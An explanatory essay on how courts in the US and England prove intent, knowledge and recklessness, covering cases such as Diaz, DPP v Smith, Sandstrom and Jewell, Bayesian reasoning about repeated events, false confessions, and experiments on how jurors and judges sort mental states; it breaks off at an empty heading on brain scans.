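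A claim of this kind also has three steps, but none concerns anyone's state of mind. The employee must first show that a particular practice has a substantially unequal effect. As a rule of thumb, guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 treat a group's success rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. If 60% of men and 30% of women pass a test, the women's rate is only half the men's. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the employee can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer with less unequal results and that the employer refuses to adopt. English law has a similar rule against "indirect discrimination", which an employer can answer by showing that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

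Feeney might have had a much stronger case under such a rule, since military service has little to do with most office jobs. But Title VII expressly exempts veterans' preferences, and a constitutional claim requires a discriminatory purpose.

An effects rule also has problems. Almost every requirement affects some groups more than others, so the rule needs a defence of necessity, and judges must decide how much a requirement helps the business. Employers may also start making decisions by race or sex, which are themselves forbidden reasons, to keep their numbers even. If a manager rejects a qualified applicant for her religion but the firm's overall figures look normal, only a rule about reasons covers the case.

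Disparate impact remains part of American law, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and in 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court recognised similar claims under the Fair Housing Act. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints against employers, moved that year to close its pending disparate-impact complaints, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these claims under Title VII, but they have to find the statistics and pay for the experts themselves.

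## How courts infer a mental state

Anyone who relies on a rule about intentions or reasons has to prove what somebody else was thinking, and that person usually denies it. Most of the proof is circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which the fact-finder can infer something nobody observed. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that no earthly court can "fathom the intentions of the mind" except through outward actions. Justice Gorsuch quoted him in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Diaz v. United States* (2024), in which a driver said she did not know what was in her car.

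Delilah Diaz drove up to a US border post from Mexico in August 2020. An officer asked her to lower a rear window, tried to wind it down himself, and heard a crunch inside the door. Officers then found 56 packages of methamphetamine, weighing just over 54 pounds and worth about $368,550, in the door panels and under the carpet of the boot. Prosecutors had to prove that Diaz knew about the drugs. She told officers that the car was her boyfriend's, but that she had seen him two or three times at most and did not know his phone number or where he lived. She was carrying two phones, and said that a friend, whom she would "rather not" name, had given her one of them and that she could not unlock it.

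These facts bear on Diaz's state of mind only indirectly, through generalisations about people, for example that smugglers seldom leave a fortune in drugs with someone who has no idea she is carrying it, and that men seldom lend cars to women they barely know. The jury had to decide whether those generalisations held for Diaz, and whether the evidence as a whole left a reasonable doubt. Such an inference can fail because the evidence is false, because the generalisation is weak or does not fit the person, or because the conclusion is likely but not likely enough. Lawyers argue at length about the evidence and the standard of proof, but they often leave the generalisation unstated, so a bad one can go unchallenged.

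Some kinds of evidence come up again and again:

| Evidence | Generalisation behind it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, such as buying poison | People seldom prepare for something they do not mean to do | Most preparations also have innocent uses |
| The means chosen, such as aiming at the chest and not the legs | People choose means that suit their ends | In a panic or a struggle people hardly choose at all |
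| Persistence, such as firing again after a miss | People who have caused an accident usually stop | The same accident can happen twice |
| Concealment, such as hiding a body or lying to the police | People hide what they know to be wrong | They also hide things out of shame or fear, or to cover up a lesser offence |
| Statements, such as a threat or an apology | People know their own aims | Threats are often bluster, and later explanations are often self-serving |
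| Gain, such as an inheritance | People tend to do what pays | Nearly everyone stands to gain from some death they would never cause |

No single piece of evidence has to prove the mental state by itself. Some American judges used to tell jurors that circumstantial evidence must rule out every reasonable explanation except guilt, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Holland v. United States* (1954) that federal judges need not say this if they properly explain reasonable doubt. Eyewitness testimony can also be wrong, and jurors have to use their experience of people to judge how likely a mistake is with either kind of evidence.

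### The natural consequences of an act

People usually intend the natural and probable consequences of what they do. A man who fires a shotgun at someone across a kitchen table, for example, almost always means to hurt him. Judges found this generalisation so useful that they turned it into a rule of law that a person intends those consequences. The rule could leave a defendant who had not intended them without a defence.

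Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the U.S. Supreme Court, went further in *The Common Law* (1881). He argued that the law should mostly judge people by an external standard: what a person of ordinary prudence would have foreseen from the facts the defendant knew. In his example, a workman on a roof throws a heavy beam into a city street at midday. If he knows the street is there, the law should treat him as having foreseen that the beam might kill someone, whether or not he did. Holmes saw the criminal law as a way of getting people to behave safely, and the beam is just as dangerous when the workman fails to foresee the harm. He accepted that actual intent matters in crimes such as attempt, where it shows what harm would probably have followed.

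On Holmes's view, a court has very little to infer. It needs to know what the workman did and which facts he knew, and can supply the rest from its idea of a prudent person. This makes cases easier to decide, but it doesn't distinguish a man who meant to kill from one who failed to think.

The House of Lords adopted something close to this view for murder. In March 1960 a police constable, Leslie Meehan, told a driver named Jim Smith to pull over. There were stolen goods in Smith's car, and he accelerated away with Meehan clinging to it. Meehan fell in front of another car and died. As Kilmuir recounts in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1961), nobody suggested that Smith meant to kill him, but the prosecution argued that he intended grievous bodily harm, meaning really serious injury. That intent was enough for murder. The trial judge told the jurors to consider what Smith must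 have contemplated "as a reasonable man". They convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to death.

The Court of Criminal Appeal thought that the jury should have considered what Smith himself had in mind, and replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. The Law Lords restored the murder conviction, according to LawTeacher's *DPP v Smith*. Viscount Kilmuir said that once the jurors were sure Smith had deliberately aimed an unlawful act at someone, "it matters not what the accused in fact contemplated" (quoted in Legum's *D.P.P. v. Smith*). He made exceptions only for defendants who could not form an intent or were not fully responsible for their actions. A sane driver who panicked and thought only of getting away could therefore be hanged for murder because a calmer man would have noticed the danger to the constable.

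The High Court of Australia refused to follow the decision in 1963, and the Law Commission proposed abolishing the rule. Dick Taverne, a Home Office minister, told the Commons in July 1967 that a new clause would reverse the *Smith* case and make the test subjective (Hansard, 1967). The clause became section 8 of the UK's *Criminal Justice Act 1967*. Under it, a court or jury is not bound to infer that a defendant intended or foresaw a result "by reason only of its being a natural and probable consequence" of his actions. It must consider all the evidence, draw whatever inferences seem proper, and decide whether he did intend or foresee the result.

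Jurors can therefore still reason from what was likely to happen to what the defendant had in mind. If Smith's jury had heard the same evidence under section 8, it might well have found that he knew a man clinging to a swerving car would be badly hurt. But it would have had to consider Smith's speed, how long Meehan held on, what Smith could see and what he later said. Because section 8 deals only with proof, it did not settle how much foresight murder requires, and English judges went on arguing about that until *Woollin*.

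### Permitted inferences and mandatory presumptions

American courts reached a similar result through the Constitution. Under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, a state must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court had already held in *Morissette* that a judge could not presume from the taking of property that the defendant intended to steal it, and in 1978 it applied the same reasoning to price-fixing. Jurors could treat an effect on prices as evidence that the companies knew it would happen, but they had to remain free to consider other evidence and decide otherwise.

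In 1976, 18-year-old David Sandstrom confessed to killing Annie Jessen. Montana charged him with causing her death "purposely or knowingly". His lawyer admitted the killing but argued, citing two court-appointed mental health experts, that a personality disorder made worse by alcohol had kept Sandstrom from acting purposely or knowingly. Over the lawyer's objection, the judge told the jurors that the law "presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences" of his voluntary acts. The jury convicted Sandstrom, and he received a sentence of 100 years.

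In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Brennan's opinion turned on what a reasonable juror could have taken the judge's sentence to mean. There were four possibilities:

| What the juror might have understood | What happens once the prosecution proves a voluntary act with ordinary consequences | Constitutional? |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted inference | The juror may find intent but need not | Yes, if reason and common sense support it on the facts |
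| A presumption that any contrary evidence removes | The juror must find intent unless the defendant produces some evidence against it | Left open |
| A presumption that the defendant must disprove | The juror must find intent unless the defendant persuades him otherwise | No |
| A conclusive presumption | The juror must find intent whatever the defendant shows | No |

The Montana Supreme Court had said that Sandstrom needed to produce only "some" contrary evidence. But nobody had told the jurors this, or even that the presumption could be rebutted. They might have understood the instruction in one of the two forbidden ways, and no one could tell from the guilty verdict whether they had, so the conviction could not stand.

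The U.S. Supreme Court's *Francis v. Franklin* (1985) shows how much the difference can matter when the evidence is close. Raymond Franklin, a prisoner in Georgia, seized an officer's pistol during a visit to a dentist and escaped with the dentist's assistant as a hostage. He pounded on the door of a man named Collie and demanded his car keys. Collie slammed the door, the gun went off, and the bullet went through the door and killed him. Seconds later, a second shot went through the door into the ceiling.

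Franklin admitted firing but said that the slamming door had startled him. Some of the circumstances supported his account. The first shot coincided with the slam, and the second was not aimed at anyone. He had let another local man go unharmed after the man said he had no car, and he did not stop Collie's wife, Collie's daughter or the hostage from leaving. But he had been pointing a loaded pistol at the door, and he told Collie's wife, "I might as well kill you." After deliberating for an hour, the jurors asked the judge to explain intent and accident again. Ten minutes after he did so, they convicted Franklin, who was on death row by the next day.

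The judge had told the jurors that a person "is presumed to intend the natural and probable consequences of his acts", but that "the presumption may be rebutted". The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was still unconstitutional, because a juror could have thought that Franklin had to rebut the presumption. The judge had also told jurors not to presume "criminal intention", but Justice Brennan thought this contradicted the earlier instruction without explaining it. If the judge had said that the jurors *could* infer intent from the shooting and its circumstances, the same jury could lawfully have reached the same verdict, provided the jurors themselves believed that Franklin had the intent.

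In *Sandstrom*, Justice Rehnquist doubted that the jurors were attentive enough to notice the difference lawyers see between "infer" and "presume". The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Connecticut v. Johnson* (1983) that a Connecticut judge had used both ideas in one sentence, telling jurors that they could infer a person's intention from his conduct and that the law conclusively presumed it. Justice Brennan answered Rehnquist in *Franklin* that jury trials rest on the assumption that jurors listen closely and follow instructions. Rehnquist's doubt about that assumption was reasonable. But even if jurors miss the distinction, it still determines what a judge may tell them and what a prosecutor may argue, so it can affect verdicts indirectly.

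### Wilful blindness

Some defendants deliberately avoid confirming a fact they believe is probably true. Courts call this wilful blindness, or deliberate ignorance, and English judges have treated it as equivalent to knowledge since the nineteenth century. An old example is an innkeeper who stays out of his back room to avoid seeing the gambling he believes is going on there.

In the leading American case, a stranger in a Tijuana bar offered a man named Jewell and his friend $100 to drive a car across the border. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right", but Jewell accepted. He later told an agent that he thought there was probably something illegal in the car, and that he had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the boot. At trial he said he had noticed a space behind the boot but had not investigated it. The space held 110 pounds of marijuana. The trial judge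 told the jurors they could convict even if Jewell was "not actually aware" of the drugs, provided that his ignorance was entirely due to "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. In *United States v. Jewell*, Browning (1976) reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things they are not certain of. He added that many couriers could truthfully swear that nobody had told them what they were carrying. If the law required positive knowledge, juries could convict those couriers only by misjudging their honesty or ignoring the law.

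Browning drew on section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, under which a person knows an existing fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. The drafters limited this rule to existing facts and kept the stricter requirement of practical certainty for the future results of someone's conduct.

Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the Ninth Circuit, objected in dissent that the jurors had heard neither half of this definition. He gave the example of a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package on holiday in Mexico. The child may deliberately avoid learning what is inside before he carries it home, yet he is completely innocent, because he has no reason to think that it contains drugs. Kennedy also thought that the instruction let jurors convict a man who honestly believed there were no drugs in the car, merely because a sensible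 person would have searched it more carefully. He added that if Jewell really was unaware of the drugs, he could not be convicted under a statute that required knowledge, even if he was to blame for being unaware.

Thirty-five years later, the U.S. Supreme Court set out a two-part test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil case about deep fryers. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had bought a fryer there made by the French company SEB. The fryer carried no US patent markings, and Pentalpha copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design might infringe any patents, without telling him that the design was a copy. He missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling to an American company.

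The lower court had required only that Pentalpha be deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The justices rejected that standard because a known risk is less than a high probability, and indifference requires no active effort to avoid learning the truth. They still ruled for SEB, eight to one. Pentalpha's president held many US patents and knew that goods made for foreign markets usually lack US markings. Justice Alito could think of no reason for the president to withhold information from his own patent lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

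Kennedy, by then on the U.S. Supreme Court, was the lone dissenter. He still thought that wilful blindness was not knowledge, and that only a legislature should extend a statute to cover it. Suppose that two couriers each put the chance of drugs in the car at 80%. One never gets round to looking in the boot, while the other deliberately avoids looking. The law treats only the second as knowing, though both have the same information. Avoiding the boot may make him more blameworthy, but it doesn't tell him what is inside. Kennedy doubted even the point about blame, because a lawyer who avoids finding out whether his client is lying on the witness stand may be less culpable than one who knowingly presents the lie.

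Kennedy's objection seems right as a point about the meaning of words. The two-part test excludes most ordinary recklessness, since a person who notices a risk and carries on has not tried to avoid learning anything. But it lets judges treat as knowledge what is better described as serious recklessness plus an effort to escape the consequences. Courts could often manage without the test. Pentalpha's silence towards its own lawyer is good evidence that it already expected him to find a patent, and Kennedy thought a jury might have inferred actual knowledge from the same facts.

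Trial judges in the western states now tell jurors about both parts of the test. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, also bars jurors from finding knowledge if the defendant actually believed there were no drugs, or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". These instructions address several of Kennedy's complaints about Jewell's trial. However, the government need not prove that the defendant's motive for avoiding the truth was to have a defence. In a 2007 case the court said that a judge could, but did not have to, tell jurors to consider whether a driver had failed to investigate because she feared for her safety.

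### When the same thing keeps happening

One suspicious event may be an accident, but repetition makes that less likely. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore gave the example of a man who hears his hunting companion's bullet whistle past his head. The man will probably blame bad aim. If a second bullet passes him soon afterwards and a third hits him, he will conclude that his companion is trying to kill him, even though each shot on its own could look like an accident.

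George Joseph Smith's trial in 1915 is the classic English case. Smith had eight brides, and the jury heard about the deaths of three (Brooke, 2016, *The Brides in the Bath*). Bessie Mundy drowned in her bath in 1912, Alice Burnham in Blackpool in December 1913, and Margaret Lofty, whom Smith had married under the name of Lloyd, in Highgate a year after Burnham. He had taken each woman to a doctor shortly before she died. The local authorities treated each death as a misfortune until a newspaper reported the last inquest. According to History by the Yard's *George Joseph Smith and the "Brides in the Bath" case*, Burnham's father and her Blackpool landlady recognised the story and went to the police.

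Prosecutors charged Smith with all three murders but tried him only for Mundy's. Normally they could not have told the jury about other crimes he might have committed, because jurors may convict a man for his character. The Court of Criminal Appeal held that evidence of the later deaths was admissible. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *R v Smith (“Brides in the Bath case”)* summarises the court's reasoning that three women were unlikely to have drowned by accident soon after marrying the same man and arranging their finances so that he would benefit if they died. The evidence proved both his act and his intention, because a man is very unlikely to hold his wife's head under water by mistake. Smith lost his appeal and was hanged in August 1915.

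Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why repetition is so powerful:

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if guilty ÷ chance of the evidence if innocent)

Suppose a shopkeeper opens three insured shops, one after another, and each burns down within a year of opening. Assume, using invented numbers, that one shopkeeper is planning insurance fraud for every 1,000 who are not, that a fraudster's shop has a 1 in 2 chance of burning in its first year, and that an innocent owner's shop has a 1 in 100 chance. Each fire is then 50 times as likely if the owner is a fraudster, so each one multiplies the odds of fraud by 50.

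This multiplication is correct only if innocent fires are independent, meaning that one innocent fire does not make the next more likely. Suppose instead that one innocent owner in 20 buys the same faulty heater for every shop he opens, that the heater burns down one shop in five, and that innocent fires have no other cause. An innocent owner's first shop still has a 1 in 100 chance of burning (1/20 × 1/5). But once it has burned, he must have the heater, so each later shop has a 1 in 5 chance. The second and third fires now each multiply the odds by only 2.5.

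| Fires so far | Odds of fraud if innocent fires are independent | Probability | Odds of fraud if they share a cause | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One | 1 to 20 | 5% | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| Two | 2.5 to 1 | 71% | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| Three | 125 to 1 | 99% | 5 to 16 | 24% |

The same three fires can therefore justify near certainty or considerable doubt, depending on whether there is an innocent cause that could repeat. An investigator can look for the heater. It is hard to think of an equivalent in George Smith's case, because the women died in different towns over two and a half years and Smith was the main thing they had in common.

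The case of Sally Clark, a solicitor whose two baby sons had died suddenly, showed English courts how badly statistical reasoning can go wrong. At her murder trial in 1999, a paediatrician put the chance of one such natural death in a family like hers at about 1 in 8,500, then squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. But brothers share genes and a home, so one natural death may make another more likely. Mothers who murder two babies are also extremely rare, so the chance of two natural deaths was not the chance that Clark was innocent. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results, but it also strongly criticised the statistics. In 1996 the same court had discouraged lawyers from taking juries through Bayes' rule because it thought this would only confuse them. The rule is still a good way to check the argument, even if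 jurors never see the calculation.

### What most people in her position know

The shopkeeper example assumed the odds before the evidence, but in a real case they need a source. At Diaz's trial, the government offered testimony bearing on them from Andrew Flood, a Homeland Security agent, who said that "in most circumstances" drivers know they are carrying drugs. He explained that traffickers who used an unwitting driver could not be sure where the drugs would end up, and would have to get them back out of the car without anyone noticing. When Diaz's lawyer questioned him, Flood agreed that traffickers sometimes use drivers who don't know.

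Diaz's lawyers relied on Rule 704(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which bars expert witnesses in criminal cases from giving an opinion "about whether the defendant did or did not have" the mental state that the crime requires. Congress adopted the rule after the trial of John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan in 1981. Experts at the trial disagreed about Hinckley's sanity, and the jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity.

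The U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that Flood had not broken the rule. Justice Thomas wrote that an expert could not say that all couriers know they are carrying drugs, since that would include Diaz, but that an opinion about most couriers left the jury to decide whether she was one of them. Her lawyers had given the jury reasons to think she was not, including a car mechanic's testimony that a driver could not have suspected that drugs were in the car. Justice Jackson added that the same reading of the rule can help defendants, for example by letting a psychiatrist tell jurors how people with severe schizophrenia usually understand their own violent acts.

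Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, called Flood an expert in mindreading. Everyone agreed that Flood could not have said that Diaz "most likely knew". Gorsuch could not see why Flood could say the same of most people exactly like her, or what the Court would do when an expert said that 99% of couriers know. He also pointed out that government agents used to testify that all couriers know, and stopped when too many cases of unwitting couriers came to light. Such testimony may also reinforce itself, because each conviction it helps win becomes another example of a courier who knew.

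Thomas's distinction is thin, but the majority was right that Flood's evidence was relevant. If nine in ten couriers know about the drugs, to invent another figure, that is a reason to suspect any given courier. But it applies equally to the one in ten who don't know, so no jury should convict on it alone. Diaz's strange story about the boyfriend and the phone was the evidence that could distinguish her from an innocent driver. Gorsuch thought prosecutors could have won with that story and the quantity of drugs, as they regularly do. Flood's reasons for his opinion were probably more useful than the opinion itself, because jurors could judge for themselves whether traffickers would risk using a courier who didn't know.

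### Confessions

After her conviction but before sentencing, Diaz admitted that she had made up the boyfriend. She had smuggled drugs before and had volunteered for this trip. Her admission is better evidence of what she knew than anything the jury had heard, because a person has access to her own thoughts that nobody else has. People also seldom admit to serious crimes they did not commit, and a true confession may include details that only the culprit could have known.

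A suspect may confess to an act but dispute the mental state. Sandstrom confessed to killing Jessen, and Franklin confessed to shooting Collie, but each denied the intent required for murder. A suspect may also truthfully describe what he did but be wrong about why, since people don't always explain their own behaviour reliably.

Some confessions are entirely false. In 1660 William Harrison, a steward in the English town of Chipping Campden, disappeared while collecting rents. His servant John Perry told magistrates that his mother and brother had murdered Harrison. All three Perrys were hanged, and about two years later Harrison came home alive. In 1989, teenagers in New York confessed to taking part in the rape of a jogger in Central Park. They went to prison, and in 2002 DNA evidence confirmed another man's statement that he had raped her and had acted alone.

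Innocent people confess because they are exhausted or frightened, because they think it is the quickest way to end the interrogation, because the police seem to offer leniency, or to protect someone else. A few come to believe they must have done it. Children and people with intellectual disabilities are especially vulnerable to making false confessions. A false confession can include convincing details, because officers can accidentally reveal them in their questions and the suspect may then repeat them.

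Some rules exclude confessions that the police obtained improperly. In England, once the defence raises the issue, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the confession was not obtained by oppression, or by anything said or done that was likely to make it unreliable. If they fail, the judge must exclude the confession even if it is true.

Corroboration rules require other evidence to support the confession. Many American states have the *corpus delicti* rule, Latin for "body of the crime", under which prosecutors must produce some independent evidence that a crime took place. The rule might have saved the Perrys if the judge had insisted on a body, but a less strict judge could have treated the slashed hat and bloodied neckband that searchers found on the road as evidence that Harrison had been killed. It would not have helped the teenagers in New York, because somebody had clearly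 attacked the jogger. Federal courts focus on whether the confession can be trusted. Under *Opper v. United States* and *Smith v. United States*, both decided in 1954, prosecutors need substantial independent evidence that supports the truth of the defendant's statements, and can then use those statements to help prove the crime. English law generally requires no corroboration, so a jury can convict on a confession alone if it is sure that the confession is true.

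These rules give weaker protection against a false confession about intent. Under the *corpus delicti* rule, prosecutors usually do not need independent evidence of the defendant's mental state, so his own words may be the only evidence that a killing was deliberate rather than reckless. A false confession to the killing itself can be disproved if the missing person returns or DNA identifies another attacker, but no laboratory test will show that a man who fired a gun was only trying to frighten someone. If he says after ten hours of questioning that he meant to kill, the best check is evidence from before the questioning began, such as a threat he sent that morning or an insurance policy he took out the week before.

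## How accurately people judge mental states

A judge who asks jurors whether a defendant killed someone knowingly or recklessly assumes that they can tell the difference. In Colorado in 2011, a knowing killing carried a mandatory prison sentence of 16 to 48 years, while a reckless killer faced two to six years and might get probation. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) reports that few researchers had tested the assumption. In one early experiment, 46 students at the University of Washington reliably distinguished only intent from negligence, with or without jury instructions. In the early 1990s, the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley had more encouraging results, with people's punishments roughly following the *Model Penal Code*'s ranking. But both teams showed each participant every version of the same story, which made it obvious what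 they were testing.

### Sorting a stated mental state

Shen's team recruited 1,326 American adults online. The team wrote 30 short stories in which a man named John causes some harm, each in five versions that differ only in what John is thinking. In one story, fans at a concert block John's view, and he throws a soda can that breaks someone's nose. Depending on the version, he wants to hurt one of them, is practically certain that he will, ignores a substantial risk of it, is careless, or is blameless. Each participant saw only one version of a story. As a check, nine criminal law professors read all 150 versions and chose the intended mental state 84% of the time.

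In the main sorting experiment, 201 people each read 30 stories with the legal definitions in front of them and picked the definition that best fitted John. Guessing would have been correct about 20% of the time.

| What the story said about John | Chose the right grade | Commonest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% | Knowledge (14%) |
| Knowledge | 50% | Recklessness (30%) |
| Recklessness | 40% | Knowledge (42%) |
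| Negligence | 48% | Recklessness (31%) |
| No fault | 88% | Negligence (8%) |

People were good at recognising purpose and innocence. But when John acted recklessly, slightly more of them judged that he had acted knowingly than recklessly, even though they had just read what he was thinking.

Other participants rated how much John deserved to be punished, from 0 to 9. They gave the highest ratings when he acted purposely, lower ones when he acted knowingly or recklessly, and lower still when he acted negligently. Their ratings for knowledge and recklessness differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those six they rated the reckless John as deserving more punishment. Neither reading the definitions nor practicing sorting changed this. Even participants who sorted at least 75% of the stories correctly showed no clear difference between their ratings for knowledge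 and recklessness.

### Clearer wording

Some of the confusion might have come from the *Model Penal Code*'s phrasing. In *Language of Mens Rea*, Ginther et al. (2014) tried to improve it in experiments with 1,613 new participants. They first simplified the definitions, for example by describing a reckless person as "aware of" a substantial risk instead of as someone who "consciously disregards" it. Correct answers rose from 40% to 47% for recklessness and from 48% to 63% for negligence, but fell from 88% to 78% for blamelessness.

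The team then rewrote the reckless versions of the stories. The share of people who correctly called John reckless was 42% when he realised that harm was "very likely" and 70% when he realised that there was "some risk". Across all the new phrases it was 59%, and in most of the errors people still judged that he had acted knowingly.

That 59% probably overstates what a judge could achieve with better instructions. The rewriting changed John's belief from thinking an injury very likely to seeing some risk of it, and instructions can't change what a defendant believed. The team had also kept only nine stories for this stage, chosen because earlier participants had been better at separating knowledge from recklessness in them. The new definitions, which are the part a judge controls, raised the recklessness score by only seven points.

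Better sorting also did not change how much punishment people assigned. With the new definitions and all 30 stories, the average punishment rating was 5.7 for purpose, 4.9 for knowledge, 4.8 for recklessness and 3.4 for negligence. It seems that many people can see the difference between knowing and reckless harm but do not think it matters much morally. The *Model Penal Code* partly reflects the same view. For most crimes defined by a harmful result, it punishes knowing and reckless harm equally, and homicide is the main exception.

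### Inferring the state from evidence

No witness at a trial can testify that the defendant was "aware of a substantial risk", so the six experiments in *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) described what a character called John did and saw, and left participants to infer his mental state. The experiments used 628 people and nine offences, such as buying stolen goods or selling alcohol to a minor. For each offence, participants had to judge what John knew about a particular fact.

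The drug-smuggling story resembles the cases of Diaz and Jewell. John often visits relatives in Mexico, including an uncle who spends time with drug dealers. In every version, border agents find cocaine at the end. In the first, John looks into a bag of drugs and puts it in the car. In the second, his uncle pays him $100 to take a bag across the border and says, with a wink, that it's just coffee. In the third, he carries what his uncle says is a birthday present. In the fourth, his uncle hides cocaine in the car while John is asleep.

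In the first experiment, 118 people chose a grade for John in all nine offences:

| Evidence | Knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence | No fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John has plainly seen the truth | 81% | 12% | 6% | 1% |
| Strong grounds for suspicion | 28% | 40% | 30% | 2% |
| Weak grounds for suspicion | 8% | 28% | 53% | 11% |
| John took care and was deceived | 3% | 4% | 20% | 74% |

A wink is consistent with several conclusions about what John believed, and the researchers accepted more than one answer as plausible, so the spread in the two middle rows does not mean that most of these participants were wrong. But when the grounds for suspicion were weak, participants who moved away from negligence usually moved towards a more serious finding.

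In later experiments, participants gave verdicts as well as grades. The researchers also told them what John thought, for example that there was "a good chance" the bag contained drugs. Under a statute that mentioned no mental state, 82% of participants convicted John when he was reckless and 88% when he knew about the drugs. The researchers then added the word "knowingly" to the statute, in bold type and with a definition. Under that wording, participants should have acquitted the reckless John, but 81% still convicted him.

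A final experiment repeated this and also asked what John's mental state had been. When John had been reckless, 33% of participants said he had acted knowingly, compared with 18% of people who had sorted the same stories without hearing what the law required. The researchers suspect that people unconsciously adjust their judgment of John's mental state to fit the verdict they think he deserves.

This can only be part of the explanation. If 81% of people convicted John and only 33% thought he knew, at least 48% convicted him while believing that an element of the crime was missing. They may have ignored the statute or decided that it was too lenient. The instructions may also have misled them. An introductory page said that a culpable mental state meant acting "either knowingly, recklessly or negligently", and a hasty reader might have thought that any of the three was enough. No one told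 participants that they had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. The experiment is good evidence that one bolded word in a statute may not change verdicts, but it is weaker evidence that no instruction from a judge could change them.

### Harmful side effects

People also disagree with lawyers about what "intentionally" means. In a 2003 study, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told some participants about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and approves the programme, and the harm follows. Other participants heard the same story, except that the programme would help the environment. According to Ginther and colleagues, 82% of the first group said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while fewer than a quarter of the second group said he helped it intentionally.

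This difference is known as the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. Other researchers have found it in several cultures and among children, along with similar differences in judgements of what an actor knew or wanted. Whether it would mislead a jury depends on the legal test for intent. The chairman knew that the harm would happen, so a court applying *Garratt v. Dailey* would also call it intentional, and an English jury applying *Woollin* could do the same. But under *Feeney*, where foresight is not enough for intent, most people's answer would be wrong.

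Employers can face the same problem over workplace injuries. In a 2012 study by Mueller, Solan and Darley, described by Ginther et al., participants judged an employer who had exposed a worker to a known danger. Among participants who read a version in which the employer was reckless, 35% said he had acted intentionally, even when he thought the chance of injury was only 3%. Such a belief falls far short of substantial certainty, and even further short of the actual knowledge of certain injury that Washington required in *Walston*.

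Philosophers disagree about whether the side-effect effect is a mistake, and *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects* (Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, 2017) describes two positions. One is that people want to blame the chairman and exaggerate his control over the harm to justify blaming him. The other is that their answers reflect competent use of the word "intentionally". Ignoring a norm such as protecting the environment may reveal something about the chairman's mind that complying with it by accident does not. Alternatively, the ordinary concept of intention may have a moral element. Some of those who think people use the word competently want the law to adopt its ordinary meaning.

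Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde argue that the asymmetry can matter in court, even though nobody is prosecuted for a helpful side effect, because jurors may apply different concepts of intention to harm. Most people consider a harmful side effect intentional if the actor foresaw it, but a sizeable minority also require the actor to have wanted it. Two defendants with identical thoughts could therefore receive different verdicts depending on who sits on the jury.

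### Judges, outcomes and character

One obvious remedy is to have professionals judge mental states. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde tested this in France, where professional judges decide nearly all criminal trials. Thirty-six judges completed the first questionnaire. They averaged almost 17 years' experience, and 24 listed criminal law as a speciality. Like lay people, the judges were more inclined to call a side effect intentional when it was bad than when it was good. In a second experiment, 32 judges were also more inclined to do so when the side effect was very bad than when it was only somewhat bad.

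Those samples are small and consist of judges who chose to answer an unpaid questionnaire. In the first experiment, about a third of the judges approached did so. The effect of severity may not be robust. In *Are Bad People More Culpable*, Strohmaier and Kneer found only limited and inconsistent effects of severity in five experiments with 1,446 participants. The actor's character had a much more consistent effect. When a company director caused a harmful side effect, participants judged that he had acted more intentionally, more knowingly and more recklessly if the story presented him as morally bad. Legal professionals showed the same pattern as lay people. This supports the old rule that juries should not normally hear about a defendant's other misdeeds, a rule prosecutors had to overcome in George Joseph Smith's case.

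Knowing how events turned out can also distort a judgement about what someone foresaw. People who know that an accident happened tend to think it was more likely beforehand than people who don't, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A juror who overestimates how obvious a danger was will find it harder to believe that the defendant missed it. In every story in *Decoding Guilty Minds*, the incriminating fact turned out to be true, so this bias may have inflated the findings of knowledge and recklessness. The incriminating fact is usually true in real trials too, since prosecutors seldom charge a courier whose bag contained nothing illegal.

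Outcomes affect blame and punishment more directly. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which people blamed identical reckless acts more harshly when the harm was severe. Kneer and Machery (2019) found that this happened partly because people inferred from the severe harm that the actor had been more careless. People also wanted a heavier penalty for severe harm even after the researchers allowed for that inference. The inference is an error if the harm was bad luck and gives no new evidence of how carefully the person acted. Wanting a heavier penalty need not be an error, because many legal systems punish a completed crime more than a failed attempt.

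### Brain scans

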